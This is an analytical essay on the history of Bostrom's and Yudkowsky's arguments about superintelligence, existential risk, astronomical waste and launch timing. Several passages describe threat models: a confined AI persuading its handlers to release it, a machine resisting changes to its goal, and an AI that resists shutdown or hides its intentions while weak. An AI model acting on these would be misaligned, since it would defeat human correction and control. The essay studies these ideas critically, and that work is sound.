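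AI researchers later made progress with backpropagation, a method Bostrom had doubted. It trains an artificial neural network by working out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it accordingly. Bostrom thought it worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. He also wondered where a machine in the real world would get such detailed feedback about its mistakes.

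In 2012 a network trained by backpropagation won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and developers still use backpropagation to train large language models. Faster chips made bigger networks practical. Language models get their feedback from the text itself, because the right answer is the next word. Bostrom was therefore right that a fairly general learning method could achieve a great deal once the hardware was fast enough, but wrong about which method and how much it would depend on new discoveries about the brain.

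### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, partly because AIs would help to design better AIs, as in Good's intelligence explosion. He also had reasons that did not depend on machines being good at AI research. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, an unchanged program would think twice as fast after that time. Once one machine had mastered a field, engineers could copy its program or connection strengths into others, whereas every human student has to start again. Developers now routinely copy trained models this way, which spreads a skill quickly but doesn't produce one that no machine has yet learned.

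Bostrom was confident that people would want superintelligence, because every step towards it would be profitable and armies would want it too. He saw no natural point along the way where opponents could plausibly call for a halt. Strong political opposition might arise once machines approached human level, but he thought that people would probably build superintelligence even if nobody could guarantee its safety. Some would not mind if machines gradually displaced humans, and the rest might be unable to agree on a ban or enforce it.

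This was almost all he wrote about danger in 1998. The December 1997 version had been more dramatic. In it he called such machines "artilects", a word from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, and described de Garis's idea that there might be a great war between "cosmists", who wanted to develop them further, and "terras", who did not. He left out both the word and the war in the later text, which suited his wish for academic respectability.

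Nobody has yet built a machine that meets Bostrom's definition. AI systems in 2026 outperform most experts at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but a superintelligence would have to be much better than the best people in practically every field. In 1998, Bostrom outlined a case for expecting superintelligence by 2033.

Much of that case came from other people. Besides the retina estimate, Bostrom took from Moravec an explanation for AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s. Research budgets fell as fast as computing became cheaper, so researchers worked for decades with machines about as powerful as an insect's brain. Bostrom concluded that past failures were poor evidence about what faster machines could do. He drew partly on Vinge for the idea that superintelligence might arrive suddenly.

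Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who later did much to popularise the singularity, published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, too late for it to influence the 1998 paper. Bostrom's own contribution was to combine hardware, software and demand in a single argument, define its conclusion carefully and support the software part with neuroscience. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he made the looser claim that readers should take seriously the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years.

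### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky (1996) was much more enthusiastic. In *Sites*, sent to the Extropians' list on 18 November, he announced his essay "Staring Into The Singularity". It included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The same message introduced "Algernon's Law", which says that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. This is close to the evolutionary optimality challenge that Bostrom and Sandberg published more than a decade later.

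He explained where this enthusiasm came from in a September 1998 message, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*. He had read a sentence in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names* about the point where the world passes beyond human understanding. He first thought that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

By 1999 Yudkowsky also had a practical reason to hurry, because he feared a war fought with nanotechnology. In a message that list member den Otter quoted on 25 March, he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a "seed AI", one that could improve itself into a superintelligence, but he expected the war before 2015. On those dates, the war would come first unless somebody sped up AI development.

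Den Otter thought that a rational person would instead do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become superhuman himself. Yudkowsky had argued that people were in no position to be choosy, and that superintelligent AIs might be no more hostile than superintelligent humans. In the same exchange, he called how such beings would treat humanity "a fifty-fifty coinflip", but he thought this chance was about ten times larger than the chance of all other happy outcomes combined. His case for haste therefore depended on his forecast of a nanotechnological war.

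In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in July 2000 to hasten AI development. Yudkowsky later added a note to the plan in which he called much of it obsolete, including the idea of developing AI by an open-source method.

Within a year he was concentrating on how to make an AI benevolent. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features and mental architecture that would achieve this. It also analysed how the AI's psychology was likely to differ from a human's, and how far those differences would depend on the designers. Building AI quickly was no longer enough if the outcome depended on its design.

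In December 2004, Yudkowsky partly explained his earlier mistake in a message that is evidently his, posted to SL4, a mailing list he had started. He recalled that he had once believed in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. When he was young, his parents and others kept telling him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, and arguing against it led him to assume that a very intelligent machine would also be good. His mistake was to extend a pattern from human minds to minds that might be built quite differently.

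This explains how he made the mistake better than it explains how he corrected it. He also remembered himself as more confident than he had been in March 1999, when he gave humans only an even chance of good treatment. But he did change direction, and the institute's aim eventually changed too. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues stated in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute existed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

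### Why superintelligence would be different

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) paid more attention to machine motives than his forecast had. He argued that superintelligence would be more than another tool because it could take over scientific research and so speed up progress in every other technology. He listed technologies it might soon invent, including uploading, cures for ageing and the revival of frozen cryonics patients, which were long-standing transhumanist hopes. It could also improve its own program and copy itself at almost no cost beyond the hardware.

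Reaching human-level AI seemed much harder to Bostrom than getting from there to superintelligence, so he thought the second step might take days instead of years. He offered no calculation for this. If he was right, people would have little time to notice and correct a badly designed machine.

Above all, he warned readers against assuming that a superintelligence would resemble a person. It might make its own plans yet have no desire for freedom, and be content to serve humanity or one particular human. The fact that human slaves usually want to be free would tell us little about a machine. A superintelligence might also have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

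Bostrom suggested that confining a superintelligence to an isolated computer might not help, because it could persuade its handlers to release it, even if it could communicate only by text. He cited "preliminary experimental evidence" from a role-playing exercise in which Yudkowsky played the machine. This evidence is weak because the people guarding him knew that releasing him would do no harm, though a real superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

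Bostrom therefore put his hopes in the machine's top-level goal, which he thought should be philanthropy. In his view, all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. If the benefits were vast, even a tiny share could guarantee a very long and very good life, so he thought including everyone was more important than arguing over exact shares. As in the FAQ, he warned against a machine that served only its builders or whoever had paid for it.

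He argued that a friendly machine would remain friendly:

1. A rational agent judges its options by how well they serve the goals it has now.
2. If its top goal is X, replacing X with another goal would usually make X less likely to be achieved.
3. So it will generally not choose to replace X.

This resembles the lasting wish to obey that Hanson, following Minsky, had suggested to Bostrom in 1997. Bostrom's argument is sound for a machine with a single, clearly defined top goal. He admitted that humans have competing drives and may have no top goal, and for this reason he recommended building superintelligence with an explicit one. Developers have not followed that advice with large language models, whose behaviour they shape mainly by training. The argument rules out only deliberate changes to a goal, so a fault could still change it.

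The same reasoning implies that a mistake in choosing the goal would be much more dangerous. A machine with the goal of making paperclips would protect that goal as firmly as a philanthropic machine would protect its own. Bostrom wrote that the paperclip maker would resist any attempt to change its goal "with all its might". An explicit, stable goal is therefore a good design only if the programmers get the goal right at the start.

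### Whether to hurry

Despite these dangers, Bostrom wanted superintelligence soon. He reasoned that if it is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face its risks anyway. As in the FAQ, he wanted it to come before advanced nanotechnology, so that people would not have to survive the dangers of each in turn. He concluded that the best way to minimise the overall risk was to create superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Moravec had made a similar case in 1988.

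Suppose people have a probability *p* of surviving superintelligence if they build it now, and *q* if they wait and prepare. Let *n* be their probability of surviving other dangers during the wait. Hurrying is better only if *p* is greater than *n* × *q*. If waiting doesn't make superintelligence any safer, then *p* equals *q* and Bostrom is right. But if preparation would raise the chance of surviving superintelligence from 50 to 60 per cent, and the chance of surviving the wait is 90 per cent, then waiting is safer, because it gives a 54 per cent chance of surviving both.

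Bostrom's demand for great care suggests that he thought preparation would help, but he did not estimate how much. The case for hurrying has also weakened since 2003. The nanotechnological war that Yudkowsky expected before 2015 did not happen, and nobody has built the general-purpose assemblers that both men feared. The same argument could still apply to other dangers, but someone would have to show that those dangers outweigh the benefits of waiting.

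### Who thought of the paperclips

Bostrom wrote in his paper that well-meaning programmers might make "a big mistake" in designing a goal system, and that the result could be a superintelligence that turned first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Writers usually credit this example to Bostrom alone, and *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter from 2025, does so too. The chapter describes a system with the task of improving a paperclip factory's output, a task that does not appear in Bostrom's paper.

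Yudkowsky used the paperclip example in public first, as far as the surviving archives show. On 11 March 2003 he wrote to the Extropians' list about "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden between 28 July and 2 August, and put it on his website within days. But he must have submitted it earlier, so he could have written his version before he saw Yudkowsky's message. He cited Yudkowsky on friendliness and confining an AI, but credited nobody for the paperclip example.

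Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits the example to Yudkowsky, who has also claimed it himself. In 2023 he offered $200 for an earlier message in which he remembered describing it more fully, but nobody seems to have produced it. He and Bostrom read each other's work and might have discussed the idea privately, or each might have thought of it independently. The general idea was older, since in 1970 Good had described a machine pursuing a pointless goal.

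In March 2003, Yudkowsky apparently explained why the prospect of hostile AI disturbed him so much. He would have minded less if such machines had qualities besides computational power. This was a reply to anyone who, like some of the people Bostrom mentioned in 1998, would accept machines displacing humans. Humanity's successors might be extremely intelligent but have nothing else that transhumanists valued.

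The point about goals is clearer in a later exchange on SL4. Keith Henson, another contributor, suggested that a paperclip-making AI might think about what paperclips are for, and then switch from metal to plastic or decide that report covers did a better job. On 15 February 2004 Yudkowsky asked why any of that would matter to a mind that wanted only paperclips. Holding papers together is a human purpose, and the machine could understand it perfectly without sharing it. Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

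Many readers have taken the example to mean that someone asks an AI for paperclips and it obeys too literally. According to the Alignment Forum entry, Yudkowsky later said he had meant that people try to give the machine a different goal, but its internal processes settle on one that seems arbitrary to humans. In the 2004 message he did not explain how the machine got its goal. Bostrom's "big mistake" could cover either kind of failure.

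### Asking what people would want

Both men also looked for a way to avoid writing out a complete list of human values. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence how people would judge possible outcomes if they had thought for a very long time, with better memories and greater intelligence. The superintelligence could also work out what people meant by a badly worded request. But it would already need the goal of answering honestly and acting on the answer, so its builders would still have to choose its top goal. Bostrom recognised this and insisted that they could not be complacent about its initial motivation.

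In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed making a version of this idea the goal itself. He called it "coherent extrapolated volition". An AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and would act where those wishes agreed. The AI would not fix the moral opinions of 2004 forever, and its programmers would not have to settle every ethical question in advance. It would also protect people from their own requests when they would regret them.

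People might still want different things, however much they learned. The programmers would also have to specify how to extrapolate their wishes, and different methods could give different answers. Bill Hibbard, an early critic of the institute, had argued in *SIAI critique* that values can only be derived from other values. If so, the procedure would have to start from values that somebody had chosen.

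Hibbard also accused the institute's supporters of contempt for the democratic process, and drafted an enforceable regulation for safe AI. Coherent extrapolated volition did not fully address his accusation. It would take everyone's wishes into account, but a small group of programmers would decide how to interpret them, without a public vote on the method.

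## Existential risk and astronomical waste

Bostrom argued for building superintelligence soon partly because it might help prevent other dangers. He had surveyed those dangers in an April 2001 talk to a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. He then expanded the talk into a paper and announced it in a note on the institute's website (Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*). The paper, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), named the worst dangers and proposed a way to classify them.

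### The definition and its grid

Bostrom sorts risks by scope, which may be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which may be "endurable" or "terminal". A risk is endurable if people could recover from the harm or learn to live with it, and terminal if the harm would kill them or permanently ruin their prospects. A life sentence in prison is personal and terminal, genocide is local and terminal, and a worldwide recession is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. They include a permanent and drastic loss of potential as well as extinction, so a disaster can qualify without killing anyone.

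A third dimension of risk is probability, by which Bostrom means the best estimate people can make at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure then.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar for an existential disaster "incredibly and unnecessarily high", since planetary-scale violence counts as a lesser disaster if humanity survives it. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be endurable in his sense, though he insisted that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. Sorting disasters by whether they are permanent does no harm in itself. The objection is stronger against the rule he based on this definition, which puts preventing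 existential disasters ahead of almost everything else.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divides existential disasters into four classes, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

- Bangs are fairly sudden disasters that wipe out intelligent life. For example, someone might release self-replicating nanobots that eat the biosphere.
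- Crunches leave people alive but permanently stop them from becoming posthuman. A world government might use advanced surveillance to crush all opposition and halt technological progress.
- Shrieks lead to a posthuman world that is only a sliver of what was possible and desirable. One uploaded mind might improve itself until nobody could resist it, and then prevent everyone else from uploading.
- Whimpers begin with a posthuman civilisation that gradually loses the things people value. Competition might slowly eliminate every mind that spends time on anything unproductive.

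Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, just above engineered diseases, and asteroids came tenth. He thought it would be "misguided" to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, a slightly higher minimum than he gave in the FAQ in 2003.

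Superintelligence could cause a bang or a shriek. In Bostrom's example of a bang, programmers ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He published this example a year before his paper about paperclips. A shriek would occur if a superintelligence served only its builders, a danger he also described in the FAQ.

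Bostrom explains the whimper in an appendix. Uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than humans do. A mind that spends resources on play has fewer left to compete with minds that never play. The winners might be productive systems that enjoy nothing and perhaps are not even conscious. A society could tax them to support the "hobbyists", but it would then fall behind societies that did not. Bostrom concludes that the only safeguard may be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. A government strong enough to direct evolution could also stop progress, which makes this remedy uncomfortably close to his example of a crunch.

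### Surviving without becoming posthuman

Bostrom's concept of existential risk is transhumanist because he counts becoming posthuman as part of humanity's potential. In "technological arrest", one of the scenarios he calls crunches, becoming posthuman turns out to be too difficult. He would call this an existential disaster even if people lived in peace and freedom for another hundred million years. He writes that without technology the chances of avoiding existential risks would be "nil", since never developing it is one of the disasters.

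Kass or Habermas might consider the same future a success. Bostrom's definition assumes that posthuman lives hold most of the value within humanity's reach, which he argued for separately by appealing to the larger range of possible lives. Someone who rejects that argument can still apply the term "existential risk" to extinction, permanent collapse and permanent tyranny, and has nearly as much reason to prevent nuclear war. Technological arrest also fits the definition badly, because if nobody could ever have become posthuman, humanity never had that potential to lose.

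In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) reworded the definition of existential risk to cover "premature" extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of the potential for "desirable future development". Extinction after billions of good years, when the stars had burned out, would not be premature. He also replaced the posthuman stage with "technological maturity", roughly the greatest achievable productivity and control over nature. The new term sounds less transhumanist, but by his definition a contented humanity that never reached technological maturity would still have suffered an existential catastrophe.

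In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential risk more simply, as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or an inescapable dystopia. He leaves enhancement and technological maturity out of the definition, and he wants people to reflect for a long time on what to do with their potential once they are safe. But he also thinks that keeping humanity forever as it is now might squander most of that potential, so he is closer to Bostrom than his wording suggests. This shared assumption is one reason some critics regard existential risk as transhumanism under another name.

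### Maxipok and the order of inventions

Existential risks call for unusual policies because people cannot learn from a disaster that ends humanity. Markets will also provide too little protection, since a country that pays to reduce the danger gets only a small share of the benefit. Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly than about existential risks.

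Bostrom proposed the "Maxipok" rule of thumb: maximise the probability of an okay outcome, one that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted it with "maximin", which recommends the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Because some risk of extinction remains whatever people do, under maximin everyone should enjoy the present as if extinction were imminent.

Maxipok ignores differences between okay outcomes. If one policy offers a 90 per cent chance of a barely acceptable future and another offers an 89.9 per cent chance of a splendid one, the first is better under Maxipok, though most people would probably choose the second. Bostrom accepted that there are other moral objectives and did not treat the rule as absolute. But on his 2002 definition, an okay outcome also has to include becoming posthuman, so someone who takes Maxipok as plain advice to keep humanity safe may not realise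 that they are also endorsing that goal.

The same paper introduced differential technological development, which Bostrom later recommended in the FAQ. He thought nobody could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if nanobots can reproduce in the wild. People have more influence over the order in which technologies arrive, so they could develop vaccines and sensors faster than biological weapons, and build defences against nanobots before many countries can make them.

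Bostrom also wanted to promote surveillance and intelligence enhancement because they could help against many dangers, though he admitted that dictators and criminals could use them too. He wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, with one possible exception. If it is important to reach superintelligence through uploading rather than AI, nanotechnology might need to come first, because it would make uploading much easier.

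Bostrom also thought that if one country insisted on developing assemblers without adequate controls, and dangerous nanobots were much easier to build than defences, other states might have a duty to attack it first. They should use no more force than necessary and might compensate its people. His example assumed that doing nothing would very probably lead to extinction. Real governments would have to rely on disputed forecasts. Bostrom ranked nanobots as the top risk, and nobody has yet built them, which is a reason to be cautious about such forecasts.

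### The simulation argument

In a 2003 paper in *Philosophical Quarterly*, Bostrom used the idea of a posthuman stage to ask whether we live in a computer simulation. Posthumans would have enormous computing power and could run "ancestor-simulations", detailed simulations of people like their own ancestors. If simulated people can be conscious and cannot tell that they are simulated, Bostrom argues that at least one of these claims is true:

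1. Almost no civilisations at our stage ever become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run large numbers of ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

If one civilisation in 1,000 became posthuman, one in 1,000 of those ran ancestor-simulations, and each that did so ran a billion, there would be 1,000 simulated histories for every real one. Bostrom did not claim to know which of the three propositions is true. But anyone who is sure that the second and third are false has to accept the first, which means humanity will almost certainly suffer an existential disaster as he defined it in 2002. Bostrom assumed that computers can produce consciousness and did not try to prove it. If they cannot, the argument fails.

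### What a second of delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost while humanity has yet to colonise the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. For simulated people, he took the computing power that advanced nanotechnology might extract from one star, 10⁴² operations a second, and divided it by 10¹⁷, his 1998 estimate for a human brain. He also gave a more cautious estimate for biological humans. The table uses a lifespan of 100 years.

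| | Simulated people | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People each star could support | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People in the whole supercluster | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost for each second of delay | About 3 × 10²⁸ | About 3 × 10¹³ |

Bostrom rounds the last figure for simulated people up to 10²⁹. Even the biological estimate comes to more than ten trillion lives a second, which makes it look as though a utilitarian should speed up technology at almost any cost. He draws the opposite conclusion:

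1. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the supercluster stays usable for one billion, a delay of ten million years wastes 1 per cent of its value.
2. An existential disaster would waste all of it, so reducing the probability of disaster by one percentage point also saves 1 per cent.
3. One percentage point of safety is therefore worth a delay of about ten million years.
4. People can realistically delay colonisation only by years or decades, so safety matters far more than speed.

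Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's priority "number one, two, three and four". The enormous populations don't affect this result, because they affect both sides of his comparison equally, but they matter when existential risk is compared with other causes, such as poverty. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on an effective altruism website, writers who cite the idea of astronomical waste to support longtermism usually mean the loss from never colonising space, not the loss from delay.

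### Future people and long odds

The argument depends on the premise that creating an extra happy person makes the world better. Total utilitarians believe this, but many people think that nobody loses anything by never being born. Bostrom also assumes that the future lives would be worth living, and calls this a weak assumption. For simulated people, it is stronger than he suggests, because a cruel ruler could create miserable minds as easily as happy ones.

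Utilitarians usually refuse to discount a benefit just because it comes later. Bostrom is right that the loss from delay would still be enormous with some discounting, but discounting would greatly change the balance between speed and safety. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year delay loses about 1 per cent of the future's value. One percentage point of safety would then be worth about ten years of delay instead of ten million.

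A different problem comes from Bostrom's claim that even "the slightest effect" on the probability of colonisation outweighs any effect on its date. Suppose a project has one chance in 10²⁰ of saving a future that would contain 10³⁸ lives. Its expected benefit is 10¹⁸ lives, more than a hundred million times the present world population. A donor who maximises expected value should fund it before any work on malaria. Yudkowsky called this kind of problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom wrote about it two years later. In the story, a mugger promises a reward so vast that his victim should hand over the money even if she is almost certain he is lying.

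Bostrom's practical case doesn't depend on such long odds, because he thought the risk of disaster was at least one in four. He also thought a million dollars would greatly increase research on existential risk, since there was so little in 2002. It is much less certain that the research would reduce the risk. At odds as long as one in 10²⁰, nobody could tell whether a project made extinction more or less likely.

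The philosopher David Thorstad challenged the argument on its own terms in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the value *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20 per cent, this is only four times the value of a single century. Eliminating this century's risk adds exactly *v*, because the same risk returns in the next century.

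Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *f* × *v*, where *v* is the value of a century. Cutting the risk from 20 to 19 per cent is therefore worth a twentieth of a century, while cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent is worth half a century. The higher someone thinks the risk will be in every century, the less value they should place on reducing it by one percentage point now.

Bostrom can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. If the risk is high this century but almost disappears afterwards, surviving the century could give humanity billions of years. Ord defends a version of this view, often called the "time of perils" hypothesis, but Thorstad finds the arguments for it unconvincing. Settling other planets, for example, would help humanity survive an asteroid but might not protect it from a hostile superintelligence. "Astronomical Waste" depends on some hypothesis of this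 kind, because at a constant risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity has only about one chance in five billion of lasting ten thousand years.

### The interests of people now alive

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view, which gives no weight to people who might never exist. On this view, if nobody alive will benefit from colonising space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person, which makes it a terrible disaster but not the only priority. But he thought there was at least a 1 per cent chance that some living people would survive long enough to benefit. In that case, a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people will die of old age before the technology arrives.

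*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) worked out this trade-off. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued in a 2025 book that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", and Bostrom replied that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. As in the FAQ, he pointed to the number of people who die every day, now about 170,000. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

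His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. An average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so any risk below about 97 per cent is acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper as a case for accepting a "non-zero chance" of human extinction, which understates the 97 per cent limit in this model.

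Bostrom then allows people to wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *p* be the initial risk, *m* the present yearly death rate (1/40), *n* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *s* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best waiting time in years is:

(1/*s*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *s*)/(*m* − *n*)]

If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends an immediate launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

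| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety work reduces it fairly slowly. If progress is very fast, the work is soon finished, and if there is almost none, waiting achieves little. Launching on the best date can still be extremely dangerous. When the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch in the model is after 9.4 years, when launching would still have about a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

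Other assumptions change the dates. People should usually wait longer if they care less about distant benefits, but launch sooner if life after the launch would be much better than life now. Giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait.

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time before AGI (artificial general intelligence) exists from a pause before full deployment. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system. The best plan is therefore often to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests improve the plan if the developers are willing to change the launch date based on the results.

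Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up.

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom advised utilitarians that a one-percentage-point gain in safety was worth ten million years of delay. In his simple timing model of 2026, the same gain is worth only about five months of delay when the risk is low, because many people now alive lose their chance of a very long life with each year of waiting.

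Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, analysed a similar trade-off for humanity as a whole, where the danger of waiting is that some other disaster will destroy civilisation. If that danger is 0.1 per cent a year, and the risk from superintelligence starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait on Binder's approach is about 38 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is about 1 per cent instead of 19 per cent.

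Bostrom may not have changed his mind. Replying to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might form part of a better one. The mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless read the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*).

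On LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years leaves out other things living people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He had discussed concern for children, which he thought concern for ageing parents would roughly balance, but he left the wish for humanity to continue to a separate analysis. This omission is serious even if only living people count, because many of them would give up some chance of a longer life to keep humanity going.

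The surgery comparison is also weak because a patient chooses whether to risk her own life, while whoever launches superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who had refused. Few people would accept a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life, but in the simple model a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than that.

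Another reader complained that Bostrom had not estimated the chance that medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom considers this possibility in the paper and finds that if death rates fell far enough before the launch, people who care about the distant future should sometimes wait decades. He told readers that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would be a good way to make a longer delay worthwhile.

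## The argument of Superintelligence

Bostrom's timing models start from a probability that superintelligence would kill everyone. He made his fullest case for taking that possibility seriously in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014). Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had already worked out the part about machine goals. The argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines could become superintelligent.
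2. Once a machine reaches roughly human level, it could become superintelligent within a short time.
3. The project that gets there first could be far enough ahead to take control of the world.
4. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal.
5. Almost any final goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off or changing it.
6. An AI that behaves well while it is weak may behave very differently once it is strong.
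7. So unless its builders give it the right goals, the first superintelligence could destroy humanity's future, even if it passes all their tests.

Most of these premises are about what could happen, so the conclusion is only that a catastrophe could happen. How worrying that is depends on how likely each step is, and most critics have disputed those likelihoods.

### Why machines could surpass people

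Bostrom compares the physical limits of brains and computers. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, and light in an optical cable is more than a million times faster. If any two parts of a brain must be able to exchange signals within a hundredth of a second, a biological brain can't be larger than about 0.11 cubic metres, but an electronic one could be as large as a dwarf planet. Every hour, a billion copies of a program could also pool everything they had learned.

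These comparisons show that brains are far from the physical limit, but speed helps only a machine that already has the right program. *Superintelligence* also covers biological routes and brain emulation, so the premise doesn't depend on AI alone.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using technology. A modern engineer is probably not much cleverer than a Stone Age hunter, but she can do far more because she has inherited tools, methods and institutions. Even a brilliant machine that quickly absorbed everything people have written might have to wait for factories and experiments, the same limit that could slow Good's intelligence explosion. This is a reason to expect slower progress, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible.

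### The takeoff formula

Bostrom calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff". It begins when a machine matches the intelligence of a typical adult and ends when it vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which would give governments time to test policies and negotiate treaties. A moderate one lasts months or years. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so people could rely only on preparations they had already made.

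The speed depends on two quantities:

Rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort may come from the AI itself, the project building it, or the rest of the world. At the "crossover", the AI's own contribution exceeds the other two combined, and from then on each improvement adds substantially to the effort behind the next.

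Let *I* be the machine's intelligence. In the simplest case all the effort comes from the machine, so optimisation power equals *I*, and recalcitrance is a constant, *k*. Then:

d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, which gives *I* = *I*₀ × e^(*t*/*k*)

This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69 × *k*. If *k* is 26 months, intelligence doubles every 18 months.

Now suppose that improvement gets easier as the machine gets cleverer, so that each doubling of intelligence halves the recalcitrance. If recalcitrance is 1/*I*, then:

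d*I*/d*t* = *I*², which gives *I* = *I*₀/(1 − *I*₀*t*)

If *t* is in years, a machine whose intelligence starts at 1 reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 8 after ten and a half months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula gives infinite intelligence at the end of the year.

Bostrom's own example also includes a constant outside effort, *c*. At first the machine contributes almost nothing, and its intelligence doubles every 18 months. After the crossover, where *I* equals *c*, d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*. The table compares this with constant recalcitrance and a doubling every 18 months.

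| Growth since the crossover | Time with constant recalcitrance | Time with falling recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 months | 7.5 months |
| 10 times | 5 years | 15.5 months |
| 100 times | 10 years | 17.7 months |
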